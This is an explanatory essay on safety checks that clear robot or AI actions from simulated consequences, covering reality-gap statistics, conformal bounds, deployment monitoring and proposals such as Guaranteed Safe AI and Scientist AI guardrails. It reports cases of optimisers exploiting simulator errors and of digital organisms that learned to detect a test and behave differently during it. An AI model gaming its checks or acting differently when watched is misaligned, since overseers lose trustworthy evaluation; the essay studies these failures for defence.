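In robot training, researchers often limit how far simulated runs stray from real data. *DexWAC* (2026) starts each simulated run from a real observation, keeps it short, and trains the policy to stay close to the original data. Jiang and colleagues start some runs near critical moments, such as points where the policy has failed before, and retrain the simulator partway through on new data from the improved policy. On LIBERO, their policies' average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. The earlier method reached 50.9% with the same amount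 of data. Jiang and colleagues also used a better simulator, so the starting points and retraining may explain only part of the gain.

A penalty works only if the builder can tell where the simulator is unreliable. A common method is to measure how much several simulators disagree, but this misses any error they share. Measuring how far a plan is from tested plans can also mislead, because a small change in speed can decide whether a glass sticks or slides. A strict penalty also blocks safe plans just because they are new.

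Some builders try to correct the optimism, but making a simulator more pessimistic does not necessarily make it better. Xu and colleagues trained their simulator on movements known to have failed. On the set of LIBERO tasks described above, it then predicted success for 30% of the failures instead of 80%, and it became much better at telling failures from successes. But it also predicted failure for 38% of the successful movements, up from 31%. On a different set, with longer tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures but also for only 1% of the successes, so its predictions were almost no help in telling them apart.

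Designers can also rule out one kind of fault when they build a simulator. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) built learned simulators with a friction-like term that can remove energy but never add it. When they let the term take either sign, the simulator learned a small false source of energy, much like the one that Sims's creatures exploited. The guarantee covers only that term. When the researchers changed a physical property whose role they had not built in, the errors were at least seven times as large as under familiar conditions.

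### Checking the chosen plan in a second simulator

A second, independently built simulator can expose a plan that looks good only because of the first one's errors. Drug researchers have tested this idea on many molecules. They search libraries of over a billion molecules with docking programs, which score how well each molecule fits a protein. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports that as the libraries grow, molecules that score well only because of faults in the scoring can come to dominate the results. The study rescored the best molecules with a different method and flagged those whose two scores did not fit the usual pattern.

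Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers made and tested 128 high-scoring molecules. The second method flagged 39 of the 77 molecules that were inactive against the target protein and none of the 51 that were active. Another method, which required more computation, did worse. It wrongly flagged 9 active molecules and caught at most 24 inactive ones.

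A second simulator helps more when its errors are less similar to the first one's. If both simulators' errors have the same scatter and a correlation of r, the second overestimates the chosen plan by r times as much as the first. In the example with 10,000 plans, where the first simulator overestimates the chosen plan by 2.7, the second would overestimate it by about 1.4 if r is 0.5. If r is 1, the second would also overestimate it by 2.7, so checking the plan with it would add no information.

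If both simulators omit the same physics, r can move towards 1 even when different teams wrote the programs. Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators rarely model batteries, although a battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the torque the motors can supply. An emergency stop that needs full torque could therefore pass in both simulators and fail on a real mobile robot.

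Much of the improvement from optimising against one simulator can disappear in another. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states for the weather simulator GraphCast until its forecasts came as close as possible to the weather that had followed. This cut the four-day error by 62% in GraphCast, but the same starting states cut it by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Some of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast, though part of the gap may be because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data. They point out that inputs designed to fool one neural network can sometimes fool another, so a good result in a second learned simulator does not prove that the improvement is real.

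The second simulator also stops being an independent check once the planner can use its results. If the planner keeps submitting new plans until one passes both simulators, it is searching for errors in both. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how the researcher Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to detect the test's inputs and stop reproducing during it. When he made the inputs match normal conditions, some organisms began to use their faster methods at random, so they sometimes passed the test.

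### Measuring error on the plans the search produces

Real tests are still needed with any of these remedies, and they have to use plans produced by the same search that will be used in operation. Otherwise, a builder can't trust the check's measured error. The search must have the same planner or policy, number of candidates, scoring rule and number of attempts after a rejection. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends testing learned simulators under heavy optimisation, to see whether a policy can exploit false contacts or loopholes in the reward.

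In the example with 100 candidate plans, paired tests of 50 randomly chosen plans would show a bias near zero and a scatter of about 1°, so the margin for a one-in-a-thousand risk would be about 3.1°. If the builder instead ran the search 50 times and tested the winning plan each time, which also takes 50 tests, the bias would be about 1.8° and the scatter about 0.8°, so the margin would be a little over 4°.

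The builder has to repeat them whenever the search becomes more powerful. Raising the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 increases the average overestimate from 1.8° to 2.7°, even with the same simulator.

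## Correcting a simulator with real tests and setting the margin

A builder who can run 100 paired tests, but not 30,000, can use several methods to learn more from them. Some correct the simulator's average, some correct its individual predictions, and some only bound its error. Each method depends on an assumption that the builder has to check.

### Correcting an average with a few paired tests

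*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the average of many simulated results using a few paired tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies it to robots in a method called SureSim. The builder simulates many cases, carries out a random selection of them on the real robot, and calculates

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) in the paired tests

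Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of a very large number of simulated runs. In 100 paired tests, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the real result minus the simulated one averages −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The corrected success rate is 0.80 − 0.10, or 0.70. Its standard error is 0.40/√100, or 0.04, so the 95% interval is about 0.70 ± 0.08.

With real tests alone, each result would have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46, and the same precision would take about 131 tests. The simulator saves 31 tests, or 24%. In the SureSim experiments, a reasonably good simulator saved 20–25%.

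The saving depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree case by case. In every row below, the simulated success rate is 80% and the real one is 70%.

| Disagreements in 100 pairs | Standard deviation of the difference | 95% interval | Real tests needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | ± 0.06 | 233 |
| 17 | 0.40 | ± 0.08 | 131 |
| 22 | 0.46 | ± 0.09 | 100 |
| 38 | 0.61 | ± 0.12 | 57 |

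The last row describes a simulator whose results are unrelated to the real ones. Using it is worse than ignoring it, because 100 paired tests then give only as much information as 57 real tests. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that this method works best with a simulator that is always wrong by the same amount.

SureSim evaluated two policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired tests at a time. For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between simulated and real results was about 0.7, and the method saved just over 25% of the real tests. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The real robot then averaged 0.98 out of 1, so its results hardly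 varied, and the simulator's errors only added noise. This situation will often arise in safety checks, because most of the plans they clear are harmless.

SureSim assumes that the paired cases are a random sample of the cases in the simulated average. The researchers had no 3D models of thousands of real objects, so they used about 2,100 models of similar objects from a library. The general policy's simulated score was 0.82 on copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the library objects. The library objects may therefore be harder, and any such difference directly affects the corrected estimate.

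The method also corrects only an average, so it can't show that a particular plan is safe. It can't establish that a harm is very rare either. If 100 paired tests contain no disagreement, the simulator could still miss a harm in up to 3% of cases, by the rule of three.

Chen and Weng's method does not need paired tests. To check whether a policy's harm rate could be as high as 10%, the builder starts an imaginary account with 1 dollar and bets against that rate before each real test. If the rate is 10%, the odds are fair and the account has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If it reaches 20 dollars, the builder can reject a rate of 10% with 95% confidence. The builder repeats this for every possible rate, and the rates that are not rejected form the confidence interval.

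If the method stakes everything on "no harm", each harmless test multiplies the account by 1/0.9, so the account passes 20 dollars after 29 tests, almost exactly the number the rule of three gives. But a single harmful result would empty the account, so a smaller stake is better when harm is likely. To help choose the stake, the method combines the predictions of many simulators, giving more weight to those that have matched the real results so far. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval is still valid because only real results change the account.

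Across Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of established methods, and 32% narrower with 30 tests or fewer. The builder can also check the interval after every test and stop at any time, which would invalidate most standard intervals. The real tests still have to be independent and represent the intended use.

### Adding a discrepancy term

Builders usually correct predictions for individual plans by adjusting the simulator's parameters until its results match the real ones. If the simulator has a structural error, this adjustment produces wrong parameter values, and more data makes builders more confident in them.

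O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, demonstrates this with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The simulator assumes that work is β times effort, and the true value of β is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, so for effort x it produces

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

O'Hagan fitted the slope β to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, the result was 0.562 ± 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571 ± 0.012, more than six standard errors below the true value. With unlimited data, it would be 0.565 with no uncertainty. The fitted slope is too low because it also has to account for the friction. The fitted friction coefficients in the cube-tossing tests similarly made up for other faults in the simulators.

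The fitted simulator is fairly accurate where the builder has data but gets worse outside that range. It predicts 3.4 units of work at an effort of 6, where the real machine delivers 3.0, and 6.8 units at an effort of 12, where the machine delivers 4.9. If the machine were a brake, a safety check using this simulator would overestimate its stopping power by 39% in the hardest stops.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding an explicit term for the simulator's error:

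real result = simulated result(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement noise

Here x is the test condition, θ the parameters, and δ the discrepancy. Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so they model it as a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve in which nearby points tend to have similar values. The data determine the correction near the tested conditions, but far from them the correction fades to zero and the uncertainty widens. They illustrated the method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk, Russia.

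With this term, O'Hagan's predictions at an effort of 1.5 improve as the data increase. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) shows theoretically that the predictions converge on the real response under certain conditions. But more data from efforts below 4 does not improve the prediction at an effort of 6. That prediction is still acceptable, but predictions get worse at higher efforts, and O'Hagan warns that even wide intervals may be too narrow outside the range of the data.

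The method also does not recover β. Slopes of 0.65 and 0.5 can both fit the data perfectly, each with a different discrepancy curve, so no number of measurements can show which slope is right. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the builder's initial assumptions about the discrepancy can therefore affect the estimated parameters however much data they collect.

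A builder should use the corrected simulator outside the range of the paired tests only if they know something about the missing physics. In O'Hagan's example, the builder knows that the loss to friction is zero at zero effort and grows with effort, which rules out many of the possible correction curves.

### Which errors real trials can remove

*Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators trained on records of past operations. It divides the simulators' error into a part that randomised trials can identify and a part that no further trials can reduce.

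The first part arises because people chose past actions for reasons the records leave out. Suppose a robot's operators had it carry full glasses only when they could see the path was smooth. A simulator trained on their records will learn that full glasses rarely spill. More records of the same kind will not correct this, but trials that assign full and half-full glasses to paths at random will.

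The second part is mainly structural error, such as the error from modeling the water in a coffee mug as a pendulum. Parikh and colleagues conclude that a trial is not worth running when this part dominates. But their result assumes the builder keeps the same form of simulator. Paired tests can still show how large the error is, and the builder can then add a discrepancy term or replace the pendulum model.

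They also prove that a system can stay wrong indefinitely about situations it never enters. Their main example is a programme that sends out HIV testing vans. If the simulator predicts few cases in a district, no van goes there, so no result ever contradicts the prediction. A safety check that blocks every fast movement has the same problem, because nobody learns which fast movements are harmless. In both cases, someone has to try the neglected option on purpose to find out whether the prediction is wrong.

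### Conformal prediction

A builder who cannot correct the error can still limit it. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. For the glass of water, it works as follows:

1. Run 99 paired tests and record the real tilt minus the simulated tilt in each.
2. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 1.8°.
3. Clear a new plan only if its simulated tilt plus 1.8° is within the 5° limit.

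If the new plan is exchangeable with the test plans, meaning that any ordering of the 100 plans is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that its error is among the 95 smallest, and so no more than 1.8°.

This guarantee requires many paired tests when the tolerated risk is small. For a risk of one in a thousand, the builder needs at least 999, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error among them.

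The guarantee also averages over all proposed plans, including those the check rejects. If the check clears 20% of plans, the 5% whose errors exceed the margin could all be among them, making up a quarter of the cleared plans. To avoid this, the builder can fix the clearance rule, then measure the error on new plans that pass it.

The assumption of exchangeability fails when the calibration data come from a simulator and the new cases are real. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measures the resulting errors. A neural network estimated a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image, and conformal prediction turned the estimate into a set of possible values. The researchers calibrated the sets on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones. In up to 43.5% of the real images,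 the set looked valid but did not contain the true value. A spacecraft that relied on such a set could start a dangerous manoeuvre without warning.

The researchers then used neural networks to make the computer-generated images look real without changing the spacecraft's position, and calibrated on the altered images. The share of such silent failures fell to at most 3.3%. The method needs real images to copy the appearance from, but not the spacecraft's position in them. It restored the promised reliability only when the tolerated error rate was 10% or more, which is far too loose for most safety checks.

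A change in the environment can also break the guarantee. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) plan safe paths using data from a generative neural network and widen the conformal regions to allow for the network's errors. Their plans remained safe under several kinds of change, but all the tests were in simulation.

### Bounds on the reality gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, bound the simulator's error over one time step. They compare the real and simulated movement in N randomly chosen situations and use the largest difference as the bound. At most a fraction ε of further comparisons will exceed it, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, N is 299.

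They then add random disturbances up to that size to the simulator and test the robot's control program in it. They did this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged one, using a very simple model that can only move forward and turn. The programs that passed steered the real robots past obstacles without further tuning.

The bound applies only to a single step, though, and a run of 20 seconds at ten steps per second has 200 steps. With ε at 1%, about two steps per run could exceed the bound. Simulating random disturbances within the bound can also underestimate the real error, because random disturbances partly cancel while a consistent bias adds up. Suppose the bound is 1 cm and nothing corrects the robot's course. A real robot that drifts 1 cm to the left at every step ends up 2 m off course, but simulated random disturbances of up to 1 cm to either side typically add up to only about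 8 cm. A builder should therefore also simulate disturbances that always push in the most dangerous direction.

A single bound can be wider than necessary where the simulator is accurate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) lets the bound vary with the robot's state and the command it receives, and gives a probability that the bound holds over the whole range of states.

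Testing complete runs avoids having to add up steps. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) shows how to do this with runs whose starting states are drawn from the conditions of actual use. If k of N runs are unsafe, the probability that the next run is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With 300 runs and no failures, the builder can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs are safe, which again agrees with the rule of three.

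### Rerunning a plan with different parameters

If the builder knows roughly how wrong the parameters might be, the check can simulate the same plan with many values for them. The safety filter by Johansson and colleagues, described at the start, did this for the mass and grip of a box. It blocked the plan at first because of the load on the motors. The slipping score of 0.733 was also just below the limit of 0.75.

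Recomputing only the riskiest moments makes this fast. Johansson and colleagues estimate that a computer running 100 simulations in parallel, each at ten times real-time speed, could try about a million parameter combinations in the time the plan takes. The number would be lower in practice. Their desktop computer ran the simulation at only 1.8 times real-time speed.

The shortcut can miss failures that build up gradually, because each recalculation starts from the positions and speeds in a single run with best-guess values. A much heavier box would have moved the arms off course before the risky moment. The researchers suggest doing several full runs to catch such failures. They checked only two moments of the plan and say real use would probably need more.

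An average score is also a poor basis for deciding whether a plan is safe. If a fifth of the likely boxes score 1, the point of failure, and the rest score 0.6, the average is 0.68, so the plan passes despite a 20% chance of failure. The builder could instead add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fail and compare the total with the acceptable risk.

The total is only as accurate as the assumed ranges. The chemistry ensemble described earlier had error bars fitted to experiments, and a robot builder can do something similar with paired tests. If more than about 10% of the real results fall outside the range that should contain 90% of them, the assumed ranges are too narrow or the physics is wrong.

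### The cost of a wider margin

A wider margin prevents some accidents but also blocks more harmless plans. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 plans a day for carrying a glass of water. The simulated tilt is 1° for 400 of them, 2° for 300, 3° for 200 and 4° for 100. The simulator's errors are normally distributed with a bias of 0.5° and a scatter of 1°. The water spills if the real tilt exceeds 5°.

| Margin | Plans cleared | Spills | Harmless plans blocked |
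|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1,000 | 46 | 0 |
| 2° | 900 | 15 | 69 |
| 3° | 700 | 2.0 | 256 |
| 4° | 400 | 0.1 | 554 |

Widening the margin from 1° to 2° blocks about 2 harmless plans for every spill it prevents. That rises to 14 plans per spill from 2° to 3°, and to 160 from 3° to 4°. The best of the four margins is therefore 3° if a spill is as bad as 100 blocked plans, and 4° if it is as bad as 1,000.

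A more accurate simulator reduces both kinds of error. If the builder removed the bias and halved the scatter, a margin of 2° would clear 900 plans with about 0.006 spills a day, as long as the errors stayed normally distributed that far from the average. The check would clear more than twice as many plans as it did with the old simulator and a 4° margin, and allow fewer spills. The plans that no longer need to be blocked can therefore justify the money spent on paired tests or better physics.

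How much a safety margin restricts a robot also depends on how often the robot meets doubtful situations. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot whose safety module was provably safe for 77.1% of its possible sensor inputs. A protective program overrode the robot for the remaining 22.9%, some of which may have been harmless. When the robot drove around a real building, the override was active in only 7.8% of steps.

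### Monitoring after deployment

Once the check is in use, every cleared action is another paired test. The builder should record the predicted and real values each time, not just whether harm occurred, because errors can grow long before the first accident. The builder should stop using the simulator to clear actions if any of four kinds of mismatch appears, at least for that type of action.

If a plan causes harm after the check has cleared it, the check should stop clearing similar plans until someone has found the cause. A few hours of false alarms usually do less harm than a second accident.

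The average error can shift after the margin is set. Suppose the margin allows for a bias of 0.5°, but the last 50 actions show an average error of 1.0°. With a scatter of 1°, the standard error of that average is 0.14°, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. As calculated earlier, overlooking an extra 0.5° of bias makes a one-in-a-thousand risk about five times as high. The builder should widen the margin at once and then look for the cause, such as a worn gripper.

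**Too many large errors.** Suppose the builder has promised that no more than 1% of errors will exceed a certain bound. The betting method can test this after every action without the false alarm that repeating an ordinary statistical test would eventually produce. The account starts at 1. Each error above the bound multiplies it by 5, and each smaller error multiplies it by 0.96. If the promise holds, the account has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the check should lose its authority if that happens. Four large errors within the first 48 actions would be enough to reach 100. If the true rate has risen to 5%, getting there takes about 110 actions on average.

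The account shrinks while there is no fault. After 1,000 good actions, it would be so small that detecting a new fault might take another 700. The builder should therefore start a new account regularly, for example every 200 actions, and accept a 1% chance of a false alarm with each one.

A new type of container, a different planner or a software update can invalidate the old error figures before any bad result appears. The check should therefore block plans affected by such a change, or send them to a person, until paired tests cover the new conditions.

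Monitoring cleared actions does not reveal false alarms, so the builder should also regularly carry out a random sample of blocked plans under harmless conditions. The results show whether the margin could be smaller. If the simulator's permission to clear actions is withdrawn, the builder needs new paired tests from the changed conditions before restoring it.

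## AI safety proposals that depend on simulated consequences

Some researchers want to apply the same kind of check to AI systems in general. Before an AI system acted, a simulator or other predictive model would estimate the consequences, and the system could go ahead only if they were acceptable. The proposals range from mathematical guarantees against any serious harm to quick tests of a robot's next movement.

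### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "Guaranteed Safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the arm with the glass of water, the specification might require the chance of a tilt above 5° to stay below one in a thousand. The verifier would have to show this for every starting state the arm could meet, not only for a sample of simulated ones.

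The definition also says that the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overestimate them conservatively. An overestimate here is a range of outcomes that contains everything that could really happen. If the water could tilt by 3° to 5°, a model that allows 2° to 7° may cause a false alarm, but it won't cause the check to pass something unsafe.

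The paper ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is at level 1, just above having no world model. Level 3 requires models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires proof that the model is a sound simplification of fundamental physics. Popular robot simulators would not reach level 4, because their softened contacts let objects overlap or creep in ways that real objects do not. The paper also ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Randomised tests are at level 3, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much it has left unchecked.

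Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guaranteed probability falls quickly over a long plan. The method of Akella and colleagues, described in the previous section, needs 299 comparisons between a real robot and its simulator to support an ε of 1%. For a 20-second run with 200 steps, the guaranteed probability is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about five in a million and roughly 600,000 comparisons. At ten steps per second, a robot could record that many in 17 hours, but consecutive steps are not independent, so the test would take longer. The largest error would probably also be larger among 600,000 comparisons than among 299, so the plan would need a wider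 margin.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing a programme based on these ideas with £59 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, describes what has changed since 2024. She writes that the original aim was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

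In late 2025, ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. David Dalrymple, then the director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second funding call for physical control systems and made cybersecurity the priority, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

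The move to software makes the world model much easier to build, because a program's code describes exactly what it should do and there are no physical properties, such as friction, to measure. There is also a precedent on real hardware from an earlier American project, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on several systems, including a manned helicopter. This shows that the software could resist attackers, but it doesn't show that the helicopter's flight could be predicted.

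ARIA still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. For climate models and other scientific models, Ammann suggests it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. That would help find mistakes, but a consistent model can still be wrong. The two invented climate models in the earlier table could both pass such a test, although their projections differ by 1.5 °C.

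### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would make predictions but have no goals. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the Scientist AI estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

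*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows how to calculate that probability under a theory τ of how the world works:

P(harm | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) · P(harm | s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is a possible next state, and the sum covers all possible next states. The system can use several theories at once, weighting each by how well it explains the data. Suppose it gives a weight of 90% to a theory in which a plan has a 0.01% chance of causing a spill, and 10% to one in which the chance is 2%. The weighted average is 0.21%, so a check with a threshold of 0.1% would block the plan, although the plan would pass under the likelier theory alone.

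Averaging over theories improves on trusting the single best simulator, but it includes only the theories the system has considered. If they all model the water in a coffee mug as a pendulum, the average shares their structural error.

In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical safety case for the predictor, arguing that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals that deceives its users. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument does not cover human misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. Of these, honest mistakes matter most for a physical safety check. The simulators in the earlier sections had no hidden goals but still gave false clearances because of wrong parameters, missing physics or unfamiliar conditions.

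LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The chip maker NVIDIA has given LawZero computing resources to train and evaluate the main components (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Paired tests will then be needed to measure how often the guardrail is right about real actions.

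### Agents that check before they act

Software agents can often try an action on a copy of the system first. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an AI agent that defends computer networks. Before the agent isolates a machine, it runs the command on a digital twin of the network to check for harmful effects, such as cutting off the only working server that translates website names into addresses. The agent can take reversible actions by itself but needs a person's approval for permanent ones.

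Robots have fewer options because "no sandbox contains a physical action", as *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) puts it. The paper's robot software, Thea, relies more on fresh measurements than on prediction. Just before the robot moves, a filter measures the free space around it and shortens or blocks the movement if necessary. Force limits and safety around people remain open problems.

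*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that a lunar robot's AI planner cannot trigger an irreversible action unless measurements have confirmed the action's preconditions, even if the planner has false beliefs about the robot's surroundings. The proof assumes that the sensor readings are true, so engineers have to test the sensors instead of verifying a neural network. The proof shows only that the conditions the designers listed were met, so the action could still turn out badly.

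AI agents can also build a simulation themselves. In *The Flip Test* (2026), a coding agent takes measurements from a single image, builds the scene in MuJoCo and reads off the predicted outcome. The agent spent most of its time measuring the image and about a quarter building and running the scene. Any mistake in the measurements becomes an error in the simulation's starting state, as when a salt shaker was modeled as a cylinder.

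*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories. According to the survey, a simulator can stand in for the real machine, but researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also pass on the machine.

### Checking whether an action can be undone

A simulator can also test whether a robot could reverse an action, which avoids having to list every harm in advance. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, describe such a check:

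1. The policy proposes an action, and the simulator computes the state it leads to.
2. A planner searches in the simulator for a series of actions that brings the robot back to within a distance δ of its previous state.
3. If the planner finds one, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the policy proposes another, and the run ends after a set number of rejections.

The method assumes that harm is permanent, so a robot that enters an unsafe state can never leave it. Under this assumption, any state from which the robot can return to safety is safe.

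The researchers compared the check with a perfect one in 300,000 simulated runs of up to ten steps, in which a robot moved at random among 15 obstacles. The check gave 264,064 false alarms with δ at 0.075 and 27,974 with δ at 0.15. It gave no false clearances at either setting, but a larger δ makes them more likely because a state close to a safe one is not necessarily safe.

They also used the check while training policies. In a task where a policy learned to balance a pole on a cart, the pole tipped too far in 77.3% of training runs without the check. In a navigation task, 4.6% of runs without the check ended in a violation. With the check, there were no violations in either task, and the policies' final scores were close to or above those of policies trained with a perfect check.

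The simulator inside the check was identical to the simulated world the robot moved in, so there was no reality gap. The results show that the search works when predictions are exact. Pflueger and Everett did not test it on a real robot.

Reversibility is also an imperfect substitute for safety. A robot arm that hits someone can move back to where it started, so a reversibility check would allow the movement if the simulator contained no people. The same check would block a robot from pouring water into a pan, because the robot can't easily put the water back.

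*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) used five physics simulators to test robots' ability to recover. Its safety models detected danger accurately, but blocking an action helped only when the robot could still avoid a trap. Otherwise, the check was useful only as an early warning to call a person.

### Checking whether a motion is possible

A learned simulator may predict a motion that no real robot could make. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) describes a gate that checks for such motions before the robot acts. It tests whether the robot could reach each predicted position in the time available, whether the motion changes too abruptly, and whether each step fits the command meant to cause it. If the simulator can predict several steps at once, the gate also compares that prediction with one made step by step. Each check produces a score, and the gate blocks the proposed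 motion if the worst score exceeds a threshold.

To test the gate, Or used recordings of a task in which a robot pushes an object across a flat surface. He altered the recordings to create invalid proposals, for example by adding a sudden jolt or pairing a movement with the wrong command. He compared the full gate with two simpler filters that use only one-step prediction error.

| Filter | Invalid proposals stopped | Valid proposals blocked |
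|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 89.2% | 4.7% |
| Prediction error, scaled by the model's uncertainty | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Full gate | 87.7% | 8.5% |

The plain prediction error did better than the full gate on both measures. But the full gate reports which condition failed, which can help an engineer find the fault. All the tests replayed recorded data, which Or acknowledges is weaker evidence than tests on a working robot.

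The 87.7% also doesn't measure how often the gate detects harm. An arm swinging through the spot where someone is standing is physically possible, and Or warns that passing the gate does not imply safety. The gate is more useful for catching faulty predictions, including some that a planner might exploit, before a separate check for harm.

### From a simulated result to a safe plan

Every check that clears a plan because of its simulated consequences relies on the same argument:

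1. The simulator represents every relevant harm.
2. The simulator's error on this plan is below a known limit.
3. In the simulator, the plan meets the specification with a margin larger than that limit.
4. Therefore, the plan is safe.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. A computer can prove that a plan meets the specification in the simulator, but it cannot prove that the simulator covers the right harms or that its error is small, because those are facts about the world. Suppose a builder has a flawless proof, but is only 99% sure that the simulator covers the relevant harms and 99% sure of the error limit. The argument then guarantees only 98% confidence that the plan is safe. (The risk may be much lower than 2%, since a plan can be harmless even if a premise is false.)

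Harms that a simulator leaves out are hard to notice because it gives no warning, as when the arm in DREAM passes through a lamp. Paired tests reveal these harms only if someone measures them, so builders also have to study accident records and talk to people who do the job. Better physics is not enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics could not predict whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

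The strength of the evidence for a known error limit varies by field. It was fairly good for the reactor model based on measured reaction rates, but too weak to support guarantees for the track tests with a pedestrian dummy or for runaway times based on computed barriers. Even a well-supported limit is credible only for plans found by the same kind of search as the tested plans.

Showing that the plan meets the specification is the easiest part, but it can still go wrong. The robot filter that tried 2,304 combinations of mass and friction proved nothing about the values in between. The specification may also be faulty. Li, Luo and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot runs in which about a quarter involved a success rule that was missing from the instructions or contradicted them. An AI model that judges the outcome from images can also make mistakes. The best of 13 such judges in one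 benchmark had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Objections and replies

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and can at best guarantee something about an approximate model over a short period. It also argues that many of the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as the human body, that are too complex to model in enough detail.

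The evidence in the earlier sections largely supports this objection. Simulators are often accurate enough to rank options or estimate averages, but rarely to guarantee the result of a single new action. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies.

Some AI safety proposals call for a world model that includes its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for known uncertainties, such as the mass of a box, but not for physics that is missing from every version of the model, as the shared errors of climate models show.

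They also argue that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument against relying on testing alone, but some strategies need much weaker assumptions than others. A lid on the glass prevents most spills however the water moves, so the builder only has to show that the lid stays on.

Their third reply is that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an agent can observe the results of its actions and correct its course. It also needs only one plan that works, while a safety check has to predict the harmful side effects of every plan it clears before the plan is carried out.

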